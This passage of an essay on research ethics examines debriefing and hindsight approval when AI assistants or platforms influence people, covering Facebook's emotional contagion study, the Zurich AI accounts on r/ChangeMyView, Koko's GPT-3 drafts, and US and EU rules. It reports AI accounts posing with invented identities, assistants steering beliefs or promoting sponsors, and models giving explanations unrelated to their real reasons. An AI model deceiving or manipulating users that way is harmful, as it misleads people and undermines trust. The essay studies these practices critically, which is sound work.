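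They should know how the assistant influenced them as well as the results. Tom needs to hear, for example, that it brought up an old quarrel whenever he mentioned a happy memory of his brother, and why it did so. The explanation can be slanted, as when Milgram sent participants his reasons for the deception along with the questionnaire. The developer may also not know exactly why its model behaved that way.

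People who approve of the influence afterwards should have a real chance to reject its result. Paul can buy cigarettes in five minutes, so the fact that he doesn't is some evidence that he accepts the result, but he can't get back the year in which he might have decided for himself. Tom may not have that chance, because his brother may no longer answer the phone. People often come to accept what they can't change, which may partly explain why Tom is glad. Even if his brother does answer, Tom may be unable to give up a false belief about him, since such beliefs can survive a full debriefing.

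Their approval should also last. Somebody could ask them again after a month and after a year, once they have talked to friends and heard other opinions, and without the assistant repeating its case in the meantime. If Tom changes his mind, that is a good reason to doubt his first answer, but if he doesn't, it is only modest reassurance. Very effective influence also produces lasting approval, much as the patients with false memories were consistent for years.

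Finally, their answers should resemble those of similar people whom the assistant has not influenced. This comparison is the best protection against an influence that creates its own approval. Researchers could borrow the method of presumptive consent and ask other smokers, and other people with difficult brothers, whether they would want the steering. Many smokers already want to quit and might welcome it, though some would object to the secrecy. Few people would probably want an assistant to turn them against a brother.

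Researchers could add such a test to Anthropic's experiment by telling all the analysts about the coin toss, then asking which option they now preferred. They would compare the answers of analysts whose agent had argued for yield per hectare, argued for cost or stayed neutral. If all three groups split about the same way, the explanation has probably removed the agent's influence. If most analysts in each steered group still prefer the option their agent argued for, their approval is mainly a result of the coin toss.

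Outsiders can be poor judges, however, if the influence taught people something. Someone who has never studied music can't easily say whether ten years of it were worthwhile, and if she disagrees with a trained musician, that doesn't show who is right. Comparing someone with the average person can also be unfair if his situation is unusual. If Tom's brother was violent, Tom has good reason to be glad, even if nearly everyone else would have refused the assistant's help.

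## What happened when people were experimented on in daily life without being asked?

Many people are angry to learn that someone experimented on them in daily life without asking, even if the measurable effect was tiny. Laboratory participants know they are in a study, so they can watch for tricks and walk out. The people in the three cases below were reading their friends' news, arguing on a forum or looking for comfort, and had no reason to expect an experiment. Nobody surveyed them properly afterwards, so most of what we know about their reactions comes from public protest.

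### Facebook's News Feed

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw to test whether emotions spread from one person to another without direct contact (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). An algorithm already chose which posts appeared in each user's News Feed, because their friends wrote more than anyone could read. During the experiment, Facebook also left out some posts containing positive words for one group of users, and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the page loaded, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

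Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 10 fewer positive words and about 4 more negative words per 10,000. The experiment's effects were very small, with the largest at 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote an average of fewer than 200 words each that week, so hiding positive posts removed roughly one positive word for every five people.

The software counted words, and nobody asked users how they felt. Word counts alone are a poor measure of mood. A few bad reactions could also go unnoticed in the average. About 155,000 people in the group shown fewer positive posts wrote something that week. If one in 10,000 of them, or about 15 people, had become seriously distressed, the published figures would look the same.

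No university review board examined the plan as human research. Hancock worked at Cornell University, where Guillory was his graduate student at the time. Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its programme for human research because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. But nobody had told the users about this study, and the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment.

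The public learned of the study when the article appeared in June 2014, almost two and a half years later. Facebook did not tell individual users whether they had been in it. The company had roughly 845 million monthly users in early 2012, and fewer than one in a thousand had been included, so most people who protested were objecting to the practice rather than to anything that had happened to them.

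The journal kept the article but published a warning about it in July, titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but he was concerned that Facebook's practices "were not fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

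Kramer, who worked at Facebook, defended the study in a public post. The company had worried that friends' happy news made people feel left out and that gloomy news drove them away from the site. Other researchers had suggested that reading about other people's happiness might be depressing, so Facebook did not know which version of the feed was worse for its users. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the article had caused and wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified that anxiety. In October 2014, Facebook announced training for its researchers and an internal panel to review sensitive studies, which still left users trusting the company to judge its own experiments.

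### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They award a "delta" to any reply that succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used 34 accounts to post comments written by language models. For each post, the models produced 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and the researchers published it after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, a model also guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

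The AI accounts posed as people, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They found that 43% of these AI-written comments included a false claim to a personal identity, such as a profession, a race or a history of trauma.

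The researchers had asked for ethical advice. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that a faculty ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four in a larger project on political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The researchers told nobody beforehand and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. According to the moderators, they also switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

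On 17 March 2025, after collecting their data, the researchers wrote to the moderators. They described the message as the disclosure step of an approved study and included a list of accounts and a draft of the results. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reports that they also asked to debrief the forum and were surprised when the moderators reacted badly. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told members on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). By then, someone who had argued with an AI account in November had gone about five months without knowing it was an AI.

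The announcement was also a poor debriefing for the people targeted. It listed the 13 accounts that were still active but not the ones Reddit had already removed, so members who had debated a removed account could not find it on the list. Nobody wrote to posters individually to explain which reply had come from a machine and what the researchers had guessed about them. The announcement did not offer posters a way to withdraw their data.

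Members called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, told The Atlantic that people had been upset about Facebook's study too, but that this one felt "a lot more personal". Facebook had hidden some friends' posts, whereas the Zurich researchers used accounts with invented lives to speak to people directly. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments on a forum with 3.8 million members, so we can't tell from the protest what share of members objected. One researcher reported receiving dozens of death threats.

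The researchers should have expected objections, even without a panel, because the community had a published rule against AI. The moderators say they would have refused permission if asked. The rule does not prove that every member would mind, but a researcher who plans to break it needs better evidence than his own guess that they won't.

### What became of the Zurich study

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Its ethics committee later promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

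The researchers initially refused the moderators' requests for an apology and a promise not to publish. After the public outcry they agreed to both, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the dataset. They wrote in their apology that the community's reaction had made them regret the discomfort the study may have caused. By protesting together, members achieved what none of them could easily have achieved alone, since a single poster who withdrew would have removed only one of more than 1,500 conversations.

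The findings still circulated, although no journal has reviewed them. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, and a Swiss research magazine repeated the draft's claim that the AI had been three to six times as successful at persuasion as human commenters. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* notes that the researchers did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the accounts the AI persuaded may also have been run by AI.

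The researchers' main defence was that people who manipulate forums don't announce themselves, so a realistic test required members not to know about it. This is a serious argument, because a laboratory participant who expects to meet an AI may be harder to fool. The researchers also pointed out that posters on this forum ask for opposing arguments, and said that they had checked every comment for harm. But the checking was looser than that suggests, because their plan allowed them to review a comment shortly after posting it, as Trott notes in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. He also found that they had falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

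Trott also rejects the claim that the bots did little harm. If AI persuasion is dangerous enough to justify a secret experiment, the researchers can't assume their own was harmless. One reply is that, unlike a propagandist, they used a limited number of accounts and intended to stop. Those limits reduce the harm, but they don't restore members' confidence that they are arguing with people, which the forum depends on.

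Other designs can answer part of the question with less deception. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally, without announcing it. Over eight weeks it shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation. A researcher who builds a chatbot like this can recruit people openly and hide only the persuasion. However, the chatbot didn't pose as a person, so the experiment can't show how well a false life story persuades people on a forum.

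In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives the conditions she would have set for the study. Most are familiar from deceptive research, including a prompt debriefing and the chance to withdraw data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She thinks the fake trauma therapist probably kept the study from qualifying as low risk, but admits she might not have predicted it. A committee reviewing a similar study could ask to see several hundred sample replies before approving it. In this case, that would probably have revealed the false identities.

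Such a study can also affect people who never appear in its data. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare online experiments like this with medical trials in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The organisers of those trials must also protect anyone the volunteers might infect. On Reddit, the equivalent group is everyone who read a fake survivor's story and believed it. The researchers recorded who had started each thread, but they had no list of its readers, so they could not debrief them.

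### Koko's peer support

Koko is a mental health service where people in distress describe a problem in a few sentences and get a short, anonymous reply from another user. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to support about 4,000 people. Users writing replies could have the model draft one, then send it, edit it or write their own. Koko used this system for about 30,000 messages.

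Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to under a minute. Koko still dropped the feature quickly. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", and that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

No review board approved the test beforehand. Morris argued that it would have been exempt from the consent requirement, and critics replied that a company shouldn't decide this for itself when its users are vulnerable. Many critics had understood from his announcement that Koko had secretly connected distressed people to a chatbot. He answered that a human had supervised every reply and that the people writing replies had chosen to use the model. By his account, recipients also saw a note that the message had been written with "Koko Bot". If so, they knew more than Facebook's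 users did, but the note may not have been clear, because users already dealt with a Koko bot that relayed messages between them.

Koko had a reasonable defence. People in distress got help faster, and a volunteer who struggles to find the right words may send a kinder message with a draft to work from. Greeting cards serve much the same purpose, and few people feel deceived when a friend signs one because they know that somebody else wrote the verse. But if a lonely man feels better because he thinks a stranger took the trouble to write to him, learning about the draft may take away that comfort.

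Debriefing is therefore harder here than in Dana's case, where the truth was good news. Koko could have avoided the problem by asking each person beforehand whether they would accept a reply written with AI. Morris gave no figures for how many recipients minded, and his remark doesn't make clear who found the messages empty, so it can't establish that most users would have objected. The high ratings don't show that users approved either, since people may have rated the messages without realising how they were written.

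### Objecting to the experiment

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended Facebook's experiment by arguing that without it, Facebook would still have decided which posts to hide, and nobody would have known how its choices affected people's moods. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion", in which people accept a company's untested practice A when it applies to everyone, but object when the company gives half of them practice B to find out which is better. If companies are criticised only when they run and publish such comparisons, they may stop publishing them, or impose whichever practice they prefer without a comparison.

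*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when inserting a catheter. He could print the steps on their badges or hang a poster in each treatment room. One group of participants rated how appropriate it would be to give every doctor a badge, another rated the posters, and a third rated a plan to assign patients to one or the other at random and then adopt whichever worked better. People often thought the experiment inappropriate even though the other two groups had found the badges and posters acceptable. The effect appeared in nine subject areas and was just as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals.

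Some participants seemed to think the director needed consent to impose a policy on half the patients but not to impose it on all of them. Others assumed experts already know, or should know, what works. Neither belief explained the whole effect.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn objected that averaging people's ratings could produce this pattern even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose half of the participants like the badge and dislike the poster, the other half feel the opposite, and everyone judges an experiment by the option they like less. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 might be as follows.

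| | Badge for everyone | Poster for everyone | Experiment with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the badge | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| People who prefer the poster | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The experiment gets the lowest average rating because each person dislikes one of its two parts. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reported that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst condition in them.

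Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues replied in 2020 with studies in which the same person rated both policies and the experiment. Many people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, which the averages can't explain. Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis then argued in *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize* (2023) that this dislike is not general. The most reasonable reading is that some people object to experiments as such, but how many do depends heavily on what the experiment compares and how the researcher describes it.

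Meyer's argument fits the Facebook experiment best, though not perfectly. Users had accepted a feed that hid posts for reasons they didn't know, and they might not have minded if it hid a few more. But many would surely have complained if Facebook had announced that it would hide their friends' good news from everyone. If so, they had reason to object to that half of the experiment, whatever they thought of experiments in general.

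The argument also offers a weak defence of Koko, since users might accept a service that openly offered AI drafts. It doesn't defend the Zurich researchers, because the forum would never have accepted fake trauma counsellors as a permanent feature. In both cases people also complained about secrecy, and a question about badges and posters doesn't measure that objection.

In the objection test, a person who says she minds what a company did could be objecting to the practice, the secrecy or the experiment itself. Facebook could have told these apart by asking one group of users about the altered feed, another about the same feed with a public notice, and a third about a secret comparison of two feeds. If only the third group objected, the company would have learned that people dislike experiments, but not that the feed had wronged them.

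### Debriefing large online populations

Facebook could have told every participant about the experiment, since it knew who they were and could put a notice at the top of their News Feed. Outside researchers find this harder. For his thesis, *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments* (Zong, 2018), Jonathan Zong built a web application that tells participants automatically. He designed it for what he calls "non-consented research", in which nobody lies to participants but they don't know they are in a study. Such research usually involves incomplete disclosure, although Zong argues that it goes further than incomplete disclosure in the laboratory, where people at least know that research is taking place.

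A researcher sends each participant a link to the application. The page shows a table of the data collected in the study, a chart of the results, and controls for opting out. Because the page is on the web, it can show each person their own records. Dana's psychologist had to explain the study to a hundred students one at a time, but software can produce a hundred thousand of these pages almost as easily as one. However, the software can't detect whether a reader is upset, as a researcher in the room could.

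Zong tried to test the system with 1,182 Twitter users who had been affected by copyright takedown notices, which are legal demands to remove material. In a survey, he asked them to imagine they had been part of a study and showed them a debriefing for it. He then asked how they would respond, whether the data collection surprised them and how they felt about being included. He recruited for about three months and offered payment through PayPal, but few people answered, and he devoted much of the thesis to working out why.

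The invitation probably put people off. A stranger was offering money to people who had recently been accused of copyright infringement, and asking them to connect their Twitter account to an unfamiliar website. This looked like phishing, so people had good reason to ignore it. A real debriefing might do better, because people may care more about something that has happened to them, but it could look just as suspicious.

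Researchers can't tell whether people who don't respond missed the message, don't care, or are too angry to deal with the researchers again. If a share *r* of participants respond and a share *q* of those object, the share of objectors among all participants could be anywhere from *rq*, if no nonrespondents object, to *rq* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

| Share who respond | Objectors among them | Lowest possible share of all participants | Highest possible share |
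|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |

If 2% of participants responded, a researcher could truthfully report that only one participant in 500 had objected, but that figure would be almost worthless. Sending everyone the same message again wouldn't help much. It would be better to pick 500 people at random from those who didn't respond and work hard to reach them, with a phone call, a better payment or a letter from someone they already trust. If 400 of them answered and 40 objected, between 8% and 28% of the 500 would object, depending on the views of the 100 who still hadn't answered. The researcher could then estimate the figure for everyone who didn't respond, with only a modest margin for sampling error.

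Even when people do respond, a low opt-out rate can be misleading. Zong warns against treating it as a success in itself, because a good debriefing may help people understand a risk that they would sensibly refuse. The rate he would want depends on the study. If a researcher holds sensitive data about vulnerable people, many of them may have good reason to remove it, and a debriefing page that persuaded them to leave it in would be a bad one.

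The researcher must also decide what to do with the data of people who never answer. Keeping it would treat silence as permission, but deleting it when only 2% respond would leave her with almost no study. She could keep only the records of people who opened the page and did not opt out, since they at least had the chance to. She would still lose most of the data, and the people who opened the page might be unusually curious or trusting.

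Zong and Matias developed these ideas further in *Bartleby* (2022), which describes a system that debriefs participants and asks for their opinions of the study.

A system like this would have suited the Zurich study. The researchers knew which posts they had answered, so they could have sent each poster a private message linking to the AI's reply. The message could have listed the personal details the model had guessed, with a button to delete them. Posters could then have learned about the experiment as soon as data collection ended, instead of searching a list of suspended accounts six weeks later. The moderators would still have objected, because the researchers hadn't asked permission beforehand.

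## Where does the comparison fail for AI assistants used by the public?

The comparison fails mainly because a psychologist knows what she did to a participant and stops before explaining it, while the developer of a public assistant often can't say how its model influences people, who keep using the model after any explanation. The developer also usually decides for itself which influences are acceptable. Outside reviewers and careful surveys could fix some of these problems, but asking individuals whether they mind being influenced can still miss a harm to the public as a whole.

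Suppose a developer wants to know whether people come back more often if its assistant lists the risks of an option before the benefits. For a month, it shows half of its users the risks first, without telling them about the test. Every answer is accurate. Most users are choosing a phone or a holiday, but one of them, Omar, is deciding whether to have back surgery.

### Use that doesn't end

A debriefing may come too late for a member of the public who has already acted on what an AI assistant said. In the psychology study, Dana believes her false score for half an hour, and the psychologist corrects it before she leaves the room. Omar, who uses an AI assistant, reads about the risks of his operation on Monday and cancels it on Thursday. If the developer explains the test at the end of the month, Omar can ask for a new date, but he may have lost his place on the waiting list.

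By then the developer may have started another test or released a new model. Suppose each test would trouble 2% of the people in it, and a regular user goes through 50 tests. If the objections fell on people at random, the share who would object to at least one test is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The real share would be smaller, because the same people would probably object to many of the tests. But a developer that judges each test separately never adds them up.

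After a year of this, Omar can't compare his opinions with the ones he would otherwise have had. The developer can partly make that comparison for him with a delayed survey. It keeps some randomly chosen users on the old version, and three months later it asks both groups about the decisions they made with the assistant's help. Then it explains the test, shows people one of their own answers in both orders because few will remember the conversation otherwise, and asks whether they object.

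This survey is probably the best fix when people keep using the assistant, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering what they used to think. But people who stopped using the assistant may not reply, and they could be the ones who minded most. The comparison group has also been using an assistant, so the survey measures only the difference between the two versions and misses any influence they share.

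A survey three months later can't help someone who has already made an irreversible decision. The developer should keep medical questions like Omar's out of the test, even though its software won't recognise some of them.

### Influence the developer can't explain

*Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, guidance from the American university William & Mary, requires researchers to specify in the debriefing what information they withheld or falsified. The developer could do this for the risks-first test because it chose the change, but it often can't for habits that the model picked up in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and a preference for renting over buying a home could emerge without anyone choosing it or writing down a reason.

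Zong quotes a definition proposed by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the economist Andreas Ortmann, under which researchers have deceived participants if the participants, once completely debriefed, think they were misled. This is close to hindsight endorsement and has the same weakness for AI assistants, because a developer that doesn't know how its model influenced people can't debrief them completely.

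The developer can still measure the influence from outside. It could invent a thousand households for which independent financial advisers split evenly between renting and buying, and ask the model to advise each one, varying the order and wording of the question. If the model recommends renting 700 times, the developer has found a bias without knowing its cause. It could tell users, but a general notice of bias did little for people who used the slanted writing assistant. Correcting the bias would help users more. However, the developer will find only the biases that someone thought to look for.

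### American research rules

The risks-first test is an experiment on people in any ordinary sense. According to a summary by Health Information & the Law, the federal definition of a human subject includes someone whose environment a researcher manipulates to obtain data, and changing an answer arguably manipulates the user's environment. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* says that research with identifiable private information also counts, so a study of users' stored conversations could qualify even if nobody altered an answer.

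Yet the rules apply only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to *To what does this policy apply?* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. A developer that pays for its own product tests therefore normally falls outside them, even if a test closely resembles Dana's. The developer may also argue that the test isn't research, because the rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge, and the test is meant only to improve a product.

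Human-subjects rules cover some company tests. They apply to tests funded by a federal grant, and a developer that tests its assistant as a medical device will normally need a review board's approval under the Food and Drug Administration's own regulations. University researchers who work with a company have to follow their university's policy, but the university may decide that the company's test is not its responsibility, as Cornell did with the Facebook experiment.

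States can go further because the federal rules don't override stricter state laws. Maryland requires all research on people there to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. In 2014 James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that this law covered Facebook's experiment. It is still unclear how much ordinary product testing the law covers. Consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, but it doesn't generally require them to get a review board's approval or debrief anyone.

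### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

European law applies to companies more directly. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a practice is banned only if it meets all these conditions.

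The risks-first test is almost certainly lawful under this article, because the order of accurate facts hardly prevents anyone from making an informed decision. A chatbot that hides a commission and talks someone into a $5 app probably causes too little harm to break the law, but one that uses the same tricks to sell a ruinous loan could break it.

A model can learn a manipulative habit in training, so it matters whether the EU AI Act's ban covers manipulation that nobody planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The relevant article of the Act covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour. But it also contains the word "purposefully", which a developer would surely cite to argue that unplanned manipulation is not covered.

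The manipulation ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left it unchanged. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people. The ban on intimate images does not apply if the person shown has explicitly consented. The manipulation ban has no such exception, so a user's later approval would not make a prohibited technique lawful, though it might be evidence that the harm was not significant.

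### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The Act's rules on testing are closer to research ethics. Articles 60 and 61 cover "high-risk" systems that a company tests on people in real conditions before putting them on the market. These include systems used for purposes on an official list, such as hiring and marking exams. The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to certain regulated products, including toys and medical devices.

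Under the European Union's *Article 60*, the company must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Competent people must oversee the test, and the company is liable for any damage. *Article 61* requires participants to give informed consent beforehand. The company must tell them the nature and objectives of the test, how long they will take part, how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and that they may refuse or leave without giving a reason.

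| | Dana's false-score study | Test under Articles 60 and 61 | Risks-first test of a released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Review board | National authority, sometimes by silence | The developer |
| Consent | Altered to hide the lie | Informed, dated and documented | Usually only general terms of service |
| Time limit | A one-hour session | Six months, plus six more if the company explains the need | None |
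| Leaving | Dana can stop and withdraw her data | Participants can leave and demand deletion of their personal data | Depends on privacy law and the product's settings |

The European consent rule is stricter than the American one because it has no general provision for deception. Article 61 requires a company to tell participants the nature of a test, which it could hardly do if it wanted to test an exam-marking system by showing students random scores, as the psychologist did. The main exception is for law enforcement authorities, who can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test has no negative effect on participants and their personal data is deleted afterwards.

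Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected. A company would probably find it much harder to reverse a change of opinion, because false beliefs often survive a debriefing.

However, these articles will rarely protect users of a general assistant. Omar's assistant is already on the market, and answering everyday questions is not a listed high-risk use. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so it is uncertain how much force the testing rules have in the meantime. European data protection law applies throughout and gives Omar some control over his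 records.

### Reviewers from outside the company

No large AI developer appears to have publicly committed to outside ethics review of its ordinary tests on users, though some individual studies do get it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial, approved by a review board, of how chatbot use affects loneliness in nearly a thousand volunteers. But those people had signed up for a study, and nobody has to seek such approval before changing the order of Omar's answer.

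University boards aren't perfectly independent either, since the psychologist's board may consist mostly of her colleagues. But its members don't lose money when they reject her plan, and she can't overrule them. Neither safeguard exists when a product manager reviews her own team's test.

A developer could hire one of the commercial ethics boards that already review drug trials. The board would need to see the developer's plans and some sample answers, and have the power to stop a test. A large company may run too many tests for outsiders to read every one, so the board could approve harmless types in advance, such as changes to the colour of a button, and examine only tests that might alter beliefs or important decisions. The developer would still choose and pay the board, and could replace a strict one, though publishing every refusal would make this harder to hide.

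Public authorities are harder to replace. The 2026 amendments make the European Union's AI Office the sole supervisor of most assistants that run on their developer's own general-purpose model. The Office can demand access to a system and explanations of it, inspect premises, appoint outside experts and impose fines. These powers go well beyond a review board's, but the Office mostly uses them to investigate possible violations and does not approve each test before it begins. It is therefore better suited to dealing with a developer that breaks the law than one that runs a lawful test its users would hate.

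### Influence that earns money

A board weighs the risk to Dana against the knowledge her study may produce, which other people can use. The risks-first test produces knowledge too, but the developer measures success by whether people come back. The developer would count the test as a success whether Omar came back because the answer was clearer or because it frightened him and he wanted reassurance.

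Advertising worsens the conflict. Salvi and colleagues note that models are expensive to run and that usage is growing faster than revenue, so companies have good reason to sell influence over what their chatbots recommend. Several are already experimenting with sponsored content, despite earlier descriptions of advertising in chat as a "last resort". The five AI models in the book experiment came from different developers but showed no significant differences in how well they promoted sponsored books. Users worried about this therefore can't rely on switching models to avoid it, because all five will promote products if their operators tell them to.

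The same experiment suggests that neutral descriptions limit a sponsor's influence better than labels do. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 27% of people chose a sponsored one, not significantly more than on the search page. Active persuasion more than doubled that share, even when the books were labeled. A developer could therefore sell the top position but forbid its model to argue for the sponsor, so that users would still see an advertisement but wouldn't get a sales pitch from the assistant advising them.

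The developer's wish to keep its users does not come from a sponsor, so this rule would not apply to the risks-first test. The developer could instead judge the test by asking people three months later whether they still think they decided well. That may reduce visits, so an outside board might have to require it.

### An explanation written by the assistant

If Omar asks the assistant why it put the risks first, it may reply, plausibly, that surgery calls for caution. The real reason was the test, but the model may have no access to its settings, and a model's account of its reasons need not match the process that produced the answer. The psychologist knows her reasons, even if she lies about them.

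Even an accurate explanation can be slanted. Zong includes framing and default settings among the choices that designers of a debriefing must make. The developer could truthfully write "We tested a clearer way to present your options" or "We tested whether seeing the risks first would bring you back more often", and the first will surely win more approval.

The developer should therefore write the explanation from the records of the test, before the test starts, and let an outside reviewer edit it. Psychologists at UNC must do much the same when they submit debriefing scripts to the review board. The reviewer could also have the developer show the original version to a random half of the people it debriefs and the edited version to the rest. If 95% approve after reading the original and 70% after reading the edited version, the 95% reflects the wording more than the test.

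None of this helps if nobody planned the influence, because then there is no test record to consult. Another company's model could search Omar's transcript for slanted passages and explain them, but it could also be wrong or have its own slant. It should at least quote the passages so that Omar can check them himself.

### Twenty-four million objectors

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If 2% of them would object to some influence, that is

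0.02 × 1,200,000,000 = 24 million people,

which is more than the population of the Netherlands. A panel of 300 people with no objectors would leave a rate of 1% possible, or 12 million. If an influence seriously distressed only one user in 10,000, it would distress 120,000 people.

A developer could answer that only the percentage matters. Each user runs the same 2% risk of being annoyed as a student in a laboratory study with that rate, and the benefits also grow with the number of users. This is a fair reply when the objections are mild, since a slightly irritating answer doesn't become more irritating because a stranger got one too. It is much weaker for serious harm. If a reaction occurs in one in 10,000 people, the psychologist can reasonably expect not to see it among her hundred students, and she is in the room if it does happen. The developer can be nearly certain that it will happen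 to thousands of people it will never meet.

Prior agreement would give some of these people a real choice. The developer could invite users to join a pool of testers, tell them which subjects the tests may concern, and let them leave at any time. If 1% accepted, it would have 12 million volunteers, far more than any psychologist has had. It would need to remind them regularly, because people forget what they agreed to months earlier. The pool would also be biased towards people who don't mind experiments. And nobody can agree in advance to an influence the developer doesn't know about, except in terms so vague that they allow almost anything.

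Debriefing a random sample would correct some of this bias. If the developer explained a test to 2,000 of the people in it, everyone answered and 2% objected, the true rate would probably lie between 1.4% and 2.6%, which is precise enough to decide whether to repeat the test. Many people will ignore the message, however, so the developer would have to work hard to reach some of them. It should also sample extra people from groups who may react badly, because if one user in 1,000 is in severe distress, a sample of 2,000 will include only about two such users.

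Debriefing only a sample of users serves the developer better than the users. The developer learns how many people mind, but everyone outside the sample keeps any false belief the test gave them and never hears an explanation. This may be acceptable if the test only changed the layout of an answer. If the sample shows that a test misled people about something important, the developer should tell everyone who took part.

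### A close vote

In a hypothetical referendum with 10 million voters, No would win by 5,010,000 votes to 4,990,000 if nobody used AI. But four million of the voters use the same assistant, whose answers slightly favor Yes and raise each user's chance of voting Yes by half a percentage point. On average, 20,000 of them switch from No to Yes. Each switch takes a vote from No and adds one to Yes, so the margin shifts by 40,000 and Yes wins by 20,000.

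More generally, if a share *u* of voters use the assistant and it shifts each user's chance of voting Yes by *d*, the lead changes by 2*ud* as a share of all votes. Here that is

2 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.4%,

twice the original lead of 0.2%. Real votes can be almost as close. In February 2014, Swiss voters approved limits on immigration by fewer than 20,000 votes out of about 2.9 million.

Now suppose somebody tells the four million users about the tilt and asks whether they mind. About 3,980,000 of them voted as they would have anyway, so many will say they don't. The other 20,000 were nearly undecided, and since they now favour Yes, they may well say that the assistant helped them think. Almost every user could sincerely approve of how the assistant influenced them, even though its combined influence reversed the result. Nobody has asked the six million voters who never used the assistant, although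 the result affects them too.

People expect newspapers, friends and advertisements to influence a referendum, but different newspapers pull in different directions. One popular assistant could push millions of people the same way without any of them noticing. The example doesn't show that this has happened. The chatbot that argued against its users' economic views for eight weeks barely changed those views, and votes are probably harder to change than survey answers.

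An ordinary survey would not reveal a shift of half a percentage point. With 1,000 people in each group, a researcher has a good chance of detecting only differences of about six points or more. Detecting a half-point shift would take roughly 157,000 in each group. A developer with a billion users could find that many people, but an outside researcher would need the developer's help.

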